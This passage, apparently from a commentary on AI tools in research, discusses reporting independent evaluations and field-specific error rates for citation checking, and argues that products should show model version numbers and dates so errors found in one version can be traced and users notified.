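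Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to consider any evaluations of a tool by independent methodologists, who gain nothing from a good result. An error rate is most useful if it comes with the field, the type of error and the number of citations tested. A cardiologist who reads that "4% of 2,000 citations in cardiology did not support the claim" knows roughly what to expect, but a geologist can't assume that the same rate applies in geology.

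Version records matter because companies often replace the model behind a product, so an error rate measured in March may be wrong by June. Authors also can't report the version they used, as Flemyng and colleagues ask, if the product doesn't show it. Every answer could carry a version number and a date. If researchers later found that one version had misread a certain kind of table, the developer could tell everyone who had received an answer from that version.
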